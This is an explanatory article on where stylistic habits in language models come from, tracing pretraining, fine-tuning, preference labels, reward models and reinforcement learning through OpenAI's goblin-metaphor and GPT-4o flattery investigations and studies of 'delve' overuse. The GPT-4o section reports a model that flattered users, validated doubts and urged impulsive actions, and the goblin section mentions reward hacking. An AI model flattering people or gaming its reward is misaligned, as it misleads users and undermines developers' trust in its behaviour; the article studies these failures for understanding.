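# Human feedback and training data as causes of stylistic habits in language models

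## Where a habit of style can enter a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people who use them a lot come to recognize their manner, such as favorite words or bullet points where a paragraph would do. A stylistic habit is a word, format or manner that a model uses more often than its makers intended, or more often than comparable human writers do. Some habits are hard to foresee. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's GPT-5 models came to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors.

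Two common explanations for a language model's stylistic habits are that people liked the style when they gave feedback on the model's answers, and that the style was already in the training data. Neither is precise enough to test, because developers train a chatbot in several stages, each with its own data, and people, other models and the chatbot itself may all have written parts of that data.

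Suppose a chatbot often uses nautical metaphors, though nobody at the company that developed it wanted it to. When a shopkeeper asks for help with the accounts, it recommends battening down the hatches before tax season and treating the cash reserve as ballast.

### The training sequence

Training begins with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, have random values. In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the network and adjust the parameters so that it predicts each next token better. The result is a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical uses. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base version of Meta's Llama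 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name and then produced fragments of web page text, including a note about the calendar for 2009. Everything that developers do to the base model after pretraining is called post-training.

The nautical habit could already be present after pretraining. English is full of worn ship metaphors, and training text with many sea novels, or a lot of a certain kind of business writing, would make "steady the ship" more probable than some plainer phrase. But a base model has no single style, because it imitates whatever kind of text it is continuing. Later stages of training can raise or lower the probabilities it learned in pretraining.

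Developers now often divide this stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its family of open models, describes pretraining, then "midtraining" on a smaller selected mixture, then an extension to long documents, all before post-training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on another open model, gives 7.1 trillion tokens for pretraining and about 100 billion for midtraining. If the same collection of sailing manuals appeared in both mixtures, its share of the second would be about seventy times its share of the first, so a model's exposure to text described as "in the pretraining data" can vary considerably.

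Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to answer prompts. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but developers now show it only prompts paired with good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these answers as "ideal responses written by humans or existing models", so a habit could come from either source. If the company hired writers and a few of them liked nautical language, the chatbot could learn it from them. If an older chatbot with the habit wrote the answers, the new one could copy it even though no person had written a nautical sentence for the fine-tuning data.

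The balance has shifted considerably from human-written to model-written answers. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the early pattern, had roughly 10,000 examples at this stage, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, had about a million, drawn largely from models such as GPT-4o. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the book, Lambert judges that model-written answers have "largely won" here.

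A habit of style can also enter through preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label saying which is better. In the classic arrangement, a paid rater follows written instructions to choose between two answers. Users also supply judgments when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two versions of a reply. Human feedback means judgments by raters or users, and excludes scores given by a model. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in a public notice on model training that human reviewers evaluate answers on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Style is not among the criteria it names, but a rater choosing between two equally accurate answers may have little else to base the choice on.

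Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a bare choice before training, as Lambert explains. A rater who found the ballast metaphor slightly livelier then counts as much as one who found the other answer wrong. The label also shows only that the chosen answer beat one alternative, so the chosen answer may still be poor. Developers usually want both answers to come from a recent version of the model in training, so earlier stages of training shape the answers that raters choose between. If neither answer mentions a ship, the raters' taste for ships can't affect the choice.

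Preference labels don't have to come from people. Developers can give a language model written criteria and have it compare the answers. According to Lambert's lecture, a human judgment costs $1 to $10 or more, and a model's costs less than a cent. Developers can also build pairs by rule, without a judge. Olmo 3's developers used both methods, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the number of pairs from each. In 125,000 pairs, the chosen answer is the one from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer is from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. A GPT model judged another 125,000. In pairs built by rule, any consistent difference between the two models works as a preference. If the larger model used more metaphors about ships, the data would favor those metaphors, even though no person or model had judged them to be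 better.

People cannot read and score every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a reward model on the preference data to give any answer a numerical score. They usually start from the model that came out of SFT. The score is an estimate, and it can contain errors that no rater made. Suppose the raters favored concrete advice, and the concrete answers they saw happened to contain more ship metaphors. The reward model may then score answers higher for the metaphors themselves. Developers can catch this by scoring a counterfactual pair, two versions of an answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature, such as the same advice on accounts with and without a ship metaphor. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves, but a chance correlation in the pairs can cause the same problem.

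In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each scored answer is called a rollout. A reward signal is any score used at this stage, and it can come from a reward model, an automated grader, users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, or a program that checks whether a sum is right. OpenAI combines several reward signals and says their relative weights shape the resulting behavior. The score usually applies to the whole answer, so a metaphor in a good answer gets credit along with the advice around it. Ship metaphors could therefore become more common because of a signal that has nothing to do with style, if they happened to appear in good answers often enough.

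Developers limit this process by penalizing the model for moving away from the reference model, the version it started from. The strength of the penalty is called beta. The reward divided by beta determines how far the probabilities can move, so a smaller beta allows more change. The penalty keeps the final model closer to the reference model's habits, both good and bad.

Developers also keep good rollouts and reuse them as example answers, sometimes within the training of a single model. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model of 2025, the developers took answers from a version near the end of one round of reinforcement learning, filtered them, and built a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 samples. Older models can also supply training data for newer ones. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated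 its synthetic data, meaning training data that a model wrote at least in part. Older models' prose probably also reaches newer models more slowly, through the web. OpenAI's crawler gathered pages for GPT-6 Astra until about May 2026, well into the period when people were posting chatbot prose online, so some of an older model's ship talk could return as ordinary web text.

### What "human feedback" and "training data" run together

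"Training data" can mean web text, example answers or preference pairs, and people often use "human feedback" for scores that no human gave. The terms also overlap, because a rater's preference label is both human feedback and training data. The claim that a habit comes "from the data and not from the feedback" therefore can't be settled for a set of labeled pairs. Finding where a habit comes from requires distinguishing at least the six sources below, each with its own test. In each test, the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest of the training the same.

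| Possible source | How the ships would get in | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Ship metaphors are common in the text, or in the midtraining mixture | Give different base models the same post-training |
| Example answers written by people | The hired writers use them | Have other writers answer the same prompts |
| Example answers written by models | An older model with the habit wrote the answers | Use a different model to write them, or take the nautical ones out |
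| Labels from people | Raters choose the answers that contain them | Have different raters, or raters with different instructions, label the same pairs |
| Labels from models | An automated grader picks them, or the model whose answers count as "chosen" writes more of them | Relabel the same pairs with people or with another grader |
| The reward model's own errors | Scores rise for a ship although the labels did not favor ships | Keep the labels and replace the reward model; score counterfactual pairs |

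Lambert's lecture repeats a rule of thumb from early debates that human preference data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while model-generated preference data has less noise but more systematic bias. If that is right, one rater's love of the sea will mostly average out among hundreds of other raters, while a model grader's preference for it will affect every batch it labels. But a taste that most raters share won't average out, and the shared tastes are the ones that could produce a habit.

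For the big commercial chatbots, outsiders can't tell how much each source contributes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists internet text and synthetic data from other models, and says that crowd workers help with "preference selection", but gives no proportions. Anthropic also uses Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Open models help only partly, because as of 2026 none comes with fully open human preference data and details of how it was collected. Outside researchers can therefore study the effect of model-made labels much more easily than the effect of human labels.

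A chatbot's style can also come from its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of a conversation. A prompt that asked for a salty old mentor would make a model talk like a sailor even if training had given it no such habit. OpenAI partly attributes its models' creature metaphors to a system prompt. Each comparison in the table therefore has to hold the system prompt fixed.

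### Cause, origin, amplification and spread

One of these sources is a cause of the habit if changing it alone would change how often the model uses nautical metaphors. Finding such metaphors in the pretraining text does not establish this, since the text contains nearly every turn of phrase and most never become habits. Finding that raters enjoy them does not establish it either, because the raters may never have seen one in the pairs they judged, or the penalty may have been strong enough to cancel the raters' influence.

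Several sources can pass this test at once, and then it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the habit each one accounts for. Suppose that after SFT the model uses a nautical metaphor in 2 answers out of 1,000, and reinforcement learning multiplies that by thirty, to 60. If the raters had been indifferent to ships, the figure would have stayed at 2, so their taste seems to explain 97 percent of the habit. If the base model had been a tenth as inclined to use nautical metaphors, the same thirtyfold growth would have ended at 6, so the pretraining text seems to explain 90 percent. Both calculations are correct, but the shares add up to 187 percent because the raters' taste multiplies a rate that depends on the pretraining text. Each share also depends on what replaces the source in the comparison. Raters who actively dislike ships would give a different number from raters who don't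 care.

It helps to separate a habit's origin, amplification and spread. The origin is the step that first gave the form a noticeable probability. Amplification is a rise in how often the model uses a form it already had. Spread is the appearance of the habit where nothing directly rewarded or taught it, as when the ships move from business advice into condolence letters, or from one model into its successor. In the made-up case, the raters amplified a habit they did not originate, so the answer to "was it the raters?" depends on which of these the question is about.

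To find where a habit began, researchers can change the base model or the example answers, or count ship metaphors in the versions of a model saved after each stage. Outsiders need the saved weights to do this count, and Instella-MoE's developers released weights from every major stage. The count shows which stage introduced the habit but not what in that stage caused it. If ship metaphors become more common during preference training, the labels may have favored them, or the reward model may have learned the wrong pattern from the labels.

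To test for amplification, the experimenter changes the raters or the reward and keeps the starting model and prompts the same. To test for spread, the experimenter rewards the habit on only one kind of prompt and counts ships on all the others. To follow the habit across generations, the experimenter trains the successor twice, once with the older model's answers among its examples and once without them. Retraining takes a lot of computation. The RLHF Book estimates that, in research on large-scale reinforcement learning, a single run with one ingredient changed takes 10,000 to 100,000 hours of GPU time (the GPU is the processor that does most of the training). Scoring counterfactual pairs with an existing reward model takes almost none by comparison, but it can only show that answers with ships get higher rewards, and the chatbot may or may not develop the habit as a result.

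## OpenAI's investigations of creature metaphors and of flattery

OpenAI has twice explained in public how ChatGPT picked up a habit that the company did not want. In April 2026 it explained the chatbot's goblin metaphors, and a year earlier it explained why an update had made the chatbot flatter users. Both explanations rely on training records and traffic data that only OpenAI has, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. In both cases, OpenAI worked backwards from a finished model to a cause. It does not report retraining the model with one factor changed.

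### The rise in goblins and the Nerdy personality

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent after the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time. OpenAI thinks the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, in which case the pre-launch levels already included some of it.

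The creatures became more common over the next few releases. The essayist David Oks (2026) collected examples in *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird*. Contractual liabilities became "legal goblins", debugging was a hunt for "chaos goblins", and one programmer counted more than twenty unprompted goblins in a single session. Futurism's *Creature Feature* mentions a user whose copy of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used the phrase "goblin with a flashlight" when referring to a bug fix. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin (reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). These examples show what the habit was like, but they are poor evidence of how often it occurred, because people post the strangest cases.

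OpenAI noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and looked at which responses mentioned goblins. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, and one called Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". Its system prompt described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and stated that the world's "strangeness must be acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed".

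Those two figures give a ratio that OpenAI does not state. Each percentage point of traffic with the Nerdy personality contained 66.7 / 2.5, or about 26.7, percent of the mentions. Each percentage point of the remaining traffic contained 33.3 / 97.5, or about 0.34, percent. An average Nerdy response therefore carried about 78 times as many mentions as an average response of any other kind. (The ratio counts mentions, so one answer with twenty goblins counts twenty times.)

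OpenAI treats the clustering as evidence against a broad internet trend, which it would have expected to spread more evenly. The clustering does count against the simplest explanation from pretraining, that ChatGPT writes "goblin" because people on the web do. But a language model adapts its vocabulary to its instructions, and a prompt that asks for playfulness and enjoyment of strangeness would probably lead any model trained on enough fantasy to mention goblins sometimes. The people who chose Nerdy may also have asked about different topics from other users. The factor of 78 therefore combines the effects of the system prompt, any training for that personality, and the users' topics. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to ask the same model the same questions with and without the Nerdy prompt, then repeat the test on a model that never had the Nerdy training.

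### What OpenAI found in the training records

OpenAI suspected that its training for following personality instructions was amplifying the habit. In reinforcement learning, a model usually writes several answers to the same task, so OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher. It did so in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

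OpenAI compared answers to the same task, so the higher scores for answers with goblins can't be explained by goblins appearing in easier tasks. But the answers were not counterfactual pairs, which would differ only in whether they mentioned a goblin. An answer with a goblin probably also has more jokes and livelier verbs, and the higher reward may have been for general playfulness. OpenAI's wording allows both readings. Its summary says "we unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but its later step-by-step account says that a playful style was rewarded and that some of the rewarded examples contained creatures.

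Whether the reward favored the word "goblin" itself or playfulness affects how OpenAI could fix the habit, but not how the habit grew, since a word becomes more common as long as the answers containing it score higher. If the reward favored the word, OpenAI could correct that and keep the playful manner. If it favored playfulness, a model that could no longer write "goblin" would probably use some other whimsical word. The raccoons and pigeons that turned up later fit the second possibility somewhat better, though a reward that favored creatures in general would produce them too.

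OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the score difference. The smallest number of datasets that can yield 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 of them positive. If the signal did not favor creatures and each dataset had an even chance of being positive, 16 or more out of 21 would be positive about 1.3 percent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation even with the fewest possible datasets, although a fluke would be more likely than 1.3 percent because OpenAI picked out this signal from among several and the datasets may not be independent of each other. In nearly a quarter of the datasets, the signal did not favor creatures, and OpenAI does not say what those datasets had in common.

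The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it could not directly explain the one-third of goblin mentions that occurred without it. OpenAI measured how often the creatures appeared throughout the training run, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the model carried the habit over from the Nerdy condition to the rest of its behavior, which reinforcement learning does not prevent.

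Equal relative increases leave the ratio between the two rates unchanged, a consequence that OpenAI does not spell out. Suppose that the rate with the Nerdy prompt rose from 20 mentions per thousand answers to 80, and the rate without it rose from 0.25 to 1. Both rates quadrupled, and the Nerdy rate was 80 times the other both before and after. Training of this kind increases goblin mentions everywhere without concentrating them further in Nerdy responses. The heavy concentration there, which led OpenAI to suspect the Nerdy training, therefore probably came mostly from the system prompt or from some earlier round of training.

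A parallel rise could also have a different cause, such as another reward signal that applied to every prompt and favored creatures. The comparison of rollouts makes this less likely, because only one signal stood out. A training run with the Nerdy reward switched off would determine whether that reward was the cause. If the rate without the prompt stayed flat in that run, the Nerdy reward would be the cause of the rise in both conditions.

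OpenAI also attributes the habit to the reuse of rollouts. Once creatures were more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became examples for SFT, and the next round of training made the model more inclined to write about creatures. To check, OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI gives no count and does not say how many of the examples came from earlier models' rollouts. Any large collection of answers would include some goblins, since people ask about folklore and role-playing games. The search shows that the SFT data could have passed on the habit, but only retraining GPT-5.5 without those examples would measure how much it did.

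Andreea Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, lists other things that OpenAI left out, including absolute rates, confidence intervals and a breakdown by type of task. The absolute rates are the most serious omission. A rise of 175 percent could mean going from 4 goblins per million answers to 11, or from 4 per thousand to 11, and an ordinary user would notice only the second. Bogdanovici also wants to know how much of the effect came from the prompt, the reward model, the SFT data, and users who imitated the model. These shares may not add up to 100 percent if the causes multiply each other, but OpenAI could still report what happens when it removes each cause on its own.

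The origin of the habit is also unexplained. Reinforcement learning can reward a mention of a goblin only after the model has written one, so the model must have had some inclination to mention creatures before the Nerdy reward was applied. That inclination could have come from pretraining text, from example answers, or from the Nerdy prompt acting on an ordinary model. OpenAI's evidence is about how the habit was amplified and how it spread, and it is fairly strong on amplification.

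### The remedies and their results

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, soon after launching GPT-5.4. Mentions of goblins and gremlins then fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, and OpenAI attributes the fall to the retirement. This is the closest the investigation comes to an experiment, because OpenAI removed the prompt without changing the model. The earlier traffic figures imply that total mentions of "goblin" would have fallen by about 66 percent if former Nerdy users had then seen the word at the same rate as everyone else. The drop is good evidence that the prompt elicited the mentions, but it doesn't show how training had given the model that tendency.

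For its later models, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favored creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

This increase is the best evidence that the habit had become part of the models' general style, since no user of GPT-5.5 could select the Nerdy prompt. It is less clear how GPT-5.5 acquired the habit. It may have learned it from the creature-filled SFT data, which older models had written. Or OpenAI may have rewarded the habit again through the Nerdy reward. OpenAI says only that GPT-5.5 did not *launch* with the Nerdy personality, and a model that began training before the discovery may well have trained on that reward too.

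OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added a line to the developer prompt, the instructions that Codex places before the user's request. Simon Willison (2026) posted the line on April 28, a day before OpenAI published its explanation. It tells the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction doesn't change the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin line, for users who want the creatures back. Anyone could run the same coding tasks with and without the line and count the mentions of goblins, which would measure how strong the habit is in GPT-5.5 and how well the instruction suppresses it.

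When GPT-5.6 launched in July 2026, an OpenAI researcher announced that the company had fixed the problem, according to *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The model would mention goblins only in moderation, where they were cute or fitting. That outcome agrees with OpenAI's diagnosis but is a weak test of it, because OpenAI had made two changes to its training. One of them, filtering creature words out of the data, would reduce mentions of goblins even if the Nerdy reward had never mattered.

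OpenAI does not appear to have published a goblin count for GPT-5.6 or the GPT-6 models that followed. A count for GPT-6 Astra, which was trained partly on text from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, would be especially useful because it would partly measure how well the filter worked.

### Whether human raters were responsible

OpenAI wrote that "we" gave high rewards to creature metaphors, but did not say who or what produced the scores. Oks writes that OpenAI trained a reward model for the Nerdy personality, and that "human raters" unknowingly gave the high rewards. He adds that these raters were scoring how well each answer followed the Nerdy prompt, and that they presumably found goblins playful and nerdy. The raters, their task and the trained reward model are Oks's additions.

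Oks also writes that including "goblin" raised the Nerdy score in 76 percent of cases, but OpenAI's figure refers to datasets. The share of datasets can differ widely from the share of individual comparisons. Suppose there were 21 datasets with 1,000 comparisons each, and the answer with "goblin" won 52 percent of the comparisons in 16 datasets and 45 percent in the other 5. It would have come out ahead in 76 percent of the datasets while winning barely more than 50 percent of all comparisons. Oks's wording implies that the scorer strongly favored goblins, but OpenAI's figure could also reflect a slight preference.

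Other retellings differ. The Decoder refers only to "a reward signal" and doesn't mention raters. 爱范儿 calls the episode reward hacking, meaning that the model found a way to score well that its makers had not intended. That term would fit poorly if raters had liked the goblins and said so. None of these writers offers evidence beyond what OpenAI published.

Three explanations fit OpenAI's description. Raters may have preferred answers with creatures, and a reward model may have learned this preference correctly, in which case human feedback caused the habit. Or the raters may have had no particular liking for creatures, and the reward model may have wrongly inferred one from their feedback. Or there may have been no raters, and an automated grader may have scored each answer against the Nerdy prompt or criteria derived from it, in which case human feedback played no direct part.

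OpenAI has the means for all of these. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, by OpenAI researchers Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), contrasts reward models trained on millions of human judgments with automated graders. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training in which an evaluator, "usually" an AI, checks a model's actions for consistency with a preference model, a "spec" or a "constitution". Pachocki was writing about alignment training in September 2026 and did not mention goblins or personalities, so this evidence is only circumstantial.

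An automated grader is the most likely of the three, though OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI says it designed the signal to encourage one personality, and places it within training for following personality instructions. A grader would need only the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to judge how well an answer fits it. Raters would have had to compare many answers, at much greater cost, for an option that produced 2.5 percent of responses, although a company can afford to pay for labels it wants. Because the prompt calls for playful language and an enjoyment of the strange, a grader could well count a goblin as a sign of nerdiness, but raters given the same prompt as their instructions might do so too.

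OpenAI could settle most of the question by saying what produced the scores. If people labeled pairs of answers, OpenAI could then count how often they chose the answer with a creature in pairs where only one answer mentions one. If they chose it in 650 of 1,000 pairs, they favored either the creatures or something that usually came with them. If they chose it in 500, but the reward model trained on their labels still gave the creature answers higher scores, the preference arose in the reward model.

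If a grader produced the scores, OpenAI could give it counterfactual pairs, such as the same debugging advice with "goblin" in one version and "bug" in the other. It could then delete the sentence about the world's strangeness from the grader's instructions and score the pairs again. If the grader no longer scored the goblin versions higher, the wording of the instructions caused the preference. If it still did, OpenAI could try a different model as the grader. OpenAI could also show the same pairs to people. If they preferred the goblin versions as much as the grader did, human feedback would still not have caused the habit, but replacing the grader with human raters would not have prevented it.

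Oks also makes a broader argument that does not depend on the raters. Drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, he compares post-training with cultural evolution. Early farmers in Mesoamerica learned to soak maize in water and ash, which releases nutrients and prevents a fatal deficiency disease. They also blew on the maize before cooking it, which did nothing. Nobody could tell which part of the procedure worked, so people copied all of it. Oks argues that a model gets a correction for every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it gets one score for a whole answer, with no indication of which features earned it. It therefore makes sense for the model to reproduce all of them, including the references to goblins.

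This explains how an irrelevant feature can gain from a score meant for something else, but not why that feature was goblins. The Mesoamerican farmers rarely saw anyone cook maize properly without the ritual, whereas a model in training writes many answers to the same task, some with a goblin and some without. If goblins don't affect the score, they will appear in both good and bad answers, and over enough answers the rewards and penalties will roughly cancel. A rare word can still become more common by chance when only a few answers contain it. But OpenAI found a consistent difference in scores across most of its datasets, which suggests that the scorer favored goblins or something closely associated with them. Coarse feedback allowed that preference to influence the model, but it doesn't explain why the scorer had the preference.

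### Users' ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI's other investigation concerned a case in which human feedback was certainly involved. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. OpenAI says that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Such flattery involves both style and what the model endorses, so this episode is a less clear example of a stylistic habit than the goblins. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

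OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, explains that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People may later wish they had not received a reply that pleased them at first, but a thumbs-up records only their first reaction.

In its longer account of May 2, OpenAI describes users' ratings as one of several contributors. The update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier conversations) and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers,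 and OpenAI believes they "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

If the training adds up weighted scores, the weakening follows from arithmetic. Suppose a user plans to quit a job to sell an app, and the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from users' ratings scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the ratings get 40 percent of the weight, the frank answer's advantage becomes 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2, or −0.2, so training now rewards flattery over frankness even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.

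Thumbs-up ratings could encourage flattery more than paid raters' labels do, because users are judging replies about their own plans, have no written instructions, and usually see only one reply. Later work at OpenAI supports the idea that ordinary users' judgments favor flattery. Sodhi and colleagues trained a reward model on the preferences of people similar to ChatGPT's users and found that it was mildly sycophantic, including a tendency to favor answers that accept the user's premise. A reward model trained on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies tended to favor direct, factually disciplined answers. However, the two groups had judged different prompts and answers, so the difference between the models isn't due only to the groups' tastes.

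OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has published less evidence for it than for its explanation of the goblins. It reports no comparison of rollouts and no measure of flattery during training. Flattery is harder to count, since a program can search millions of answers for "goblin" but somebody has to judge whether praise is excessive. The rollback shows that something in the update caused the change, but not which part, because OpenAI withdrew all the parts together. OpenAI does not report making a version of the update without the ratings signal, which would have been the obvious comparison.

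Human feedback also helped the flattering model reach the public, apart from any effect it had on training. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard automated evaluations also looked good, though none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI put the users' approval above the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

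OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to let behavioral problems block a release. It is unclear how well this has worked. The headline of TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, from September 2026, cites some users who say the flattery is as bad as ever, but the reporter ran five tests and wrote that they "told a different story". OpenAI also promised in April 2025 that users could choose from several default personalities, so that a single manner would not have to suit 500 million people a week. Nerdy became one of those personalities.

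## Experiments on which styles human raters prefer

OpenAI has not said whether human raters contributed to the goblins, but outsiders can study raters' preferences directly by asking people to choose between texts or by analyzing choices people have already made. The habit they have studied most closely is the overuse of certain words, especially "delve", that became much more common in scientific papers after ChatGPT appeared. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University have published two studies of why language models overuse these words.

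### The search for the source of "delve"

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words that were much more frequent in 2024 than in 2020. They excluded words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and stopped when they had 50. Then they had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones. Twenty-one of the 50 words were more frequent in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in PubMed, and ChatGPT used it 183 times per million.

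Juzek and Ward tested whether ChatGPT uses these 21 words so often because they are common in pretraining text. OpenAI has not released ChatGPT's training data, so they counted the words in four collections of the kind it might contain: preprint abstracts, news text, Wikipedia and PubMed. "Delves" appeared no more than 3.2 times per million words in any of them. Juzek and Ward conclude that the 21 words are far more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in any of the collections, but their table has four exceptions. "Surpasses" appears 11 times per million words in preprint abstracts and only 4 times in ChatGPT's abstracts, and "surpassing", "realm" and "boasts" are also more common in at least one collection. For the other 17 words, including every form of "delve", ChatGPT isn't just reproducing the average of such text, but it could still be imitating some narrower kind of writing that the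 four collections barely cover.

The newer GPT-4o-mini had a different vocabulary from ChatGPT-3.5. Given the same summaries, it used "underscore" 1,365 times per million words, compared with 18 for ChatGPT-3.5, and "delves" 23 times. People's use of "underscore" did not rise 75-fold between the two models, so the difference probably comes from something OpenAI did in training, though it could have been at any stage.

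Juzek and Ward also used an entropy measure to test how predictable the abstracts were to two versions of Meta's Llama 2, with lower scores meaning more predictable text. ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly less predictable than human ones to the base model (1.633 against 1.616) but more predictable to the chat version (0.886 against 1.051). This suggests that post-training contributes to ChatGPT's style, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the chat version had also gone through SFT. Nor does it show that post-training caused the overuse of the 21 words, because ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in other ways too.

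In a direct test of raters' preferences, 201 people in India chose between two abstracts of the same paper. ChatGPT-3.5 had written both, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. In the 607 ratings of such pairs that remained after exclusions, raters slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the preference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174).

Half of the 30 pairs of abstracts had a form of "delve" in the first sentence, and in those pairs participants chose the plain version about 58 percent of the time. In the other half, they chose the version with the overused words about 52 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Juzek and Ward call the experiment inconclusive. They suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI, and that forcing ChatGPT to include words like "surpasses" made some of the abstracts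 worse.

### The Llama comparison and the second experiment

To choose which words to study in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) used two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, the base model and Instruct, whose post-training includes DPO. They gave both models the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, had them write continuations, and compared the words in the two sets, each of more than two million words.

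| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |

Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and 813 of them were also more frequent in its output than in the real second halves of the abstracts. The list therefore contains words the model overuses by human standards. But it also contains "radar", because a few of the abstracts were about radar and Instruct kept to the topic better than Base. The biggest percentages are also imprecise, because a rate of 0.6 per million in a collection this size means Base used the word once or twice.

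Juzek and Ward gave each word a score, its percentage increase divided by 1,000, and scored a text by adding up its words' scores. "Underscore" scores 2.8, and "of", which rose by 2 percent, scores almost zero. For each of 50 papers, they had Llama Instruct write 500 abstracts from the same keywords. They discarded abstracts that were too long or short or that contained any of the 21 words from their first study, so "delve" was not in the experiment. They then paired the highest-scoring abstract for each paper with the lowest-scoring one and kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7. Both kinds were about 105 words long.

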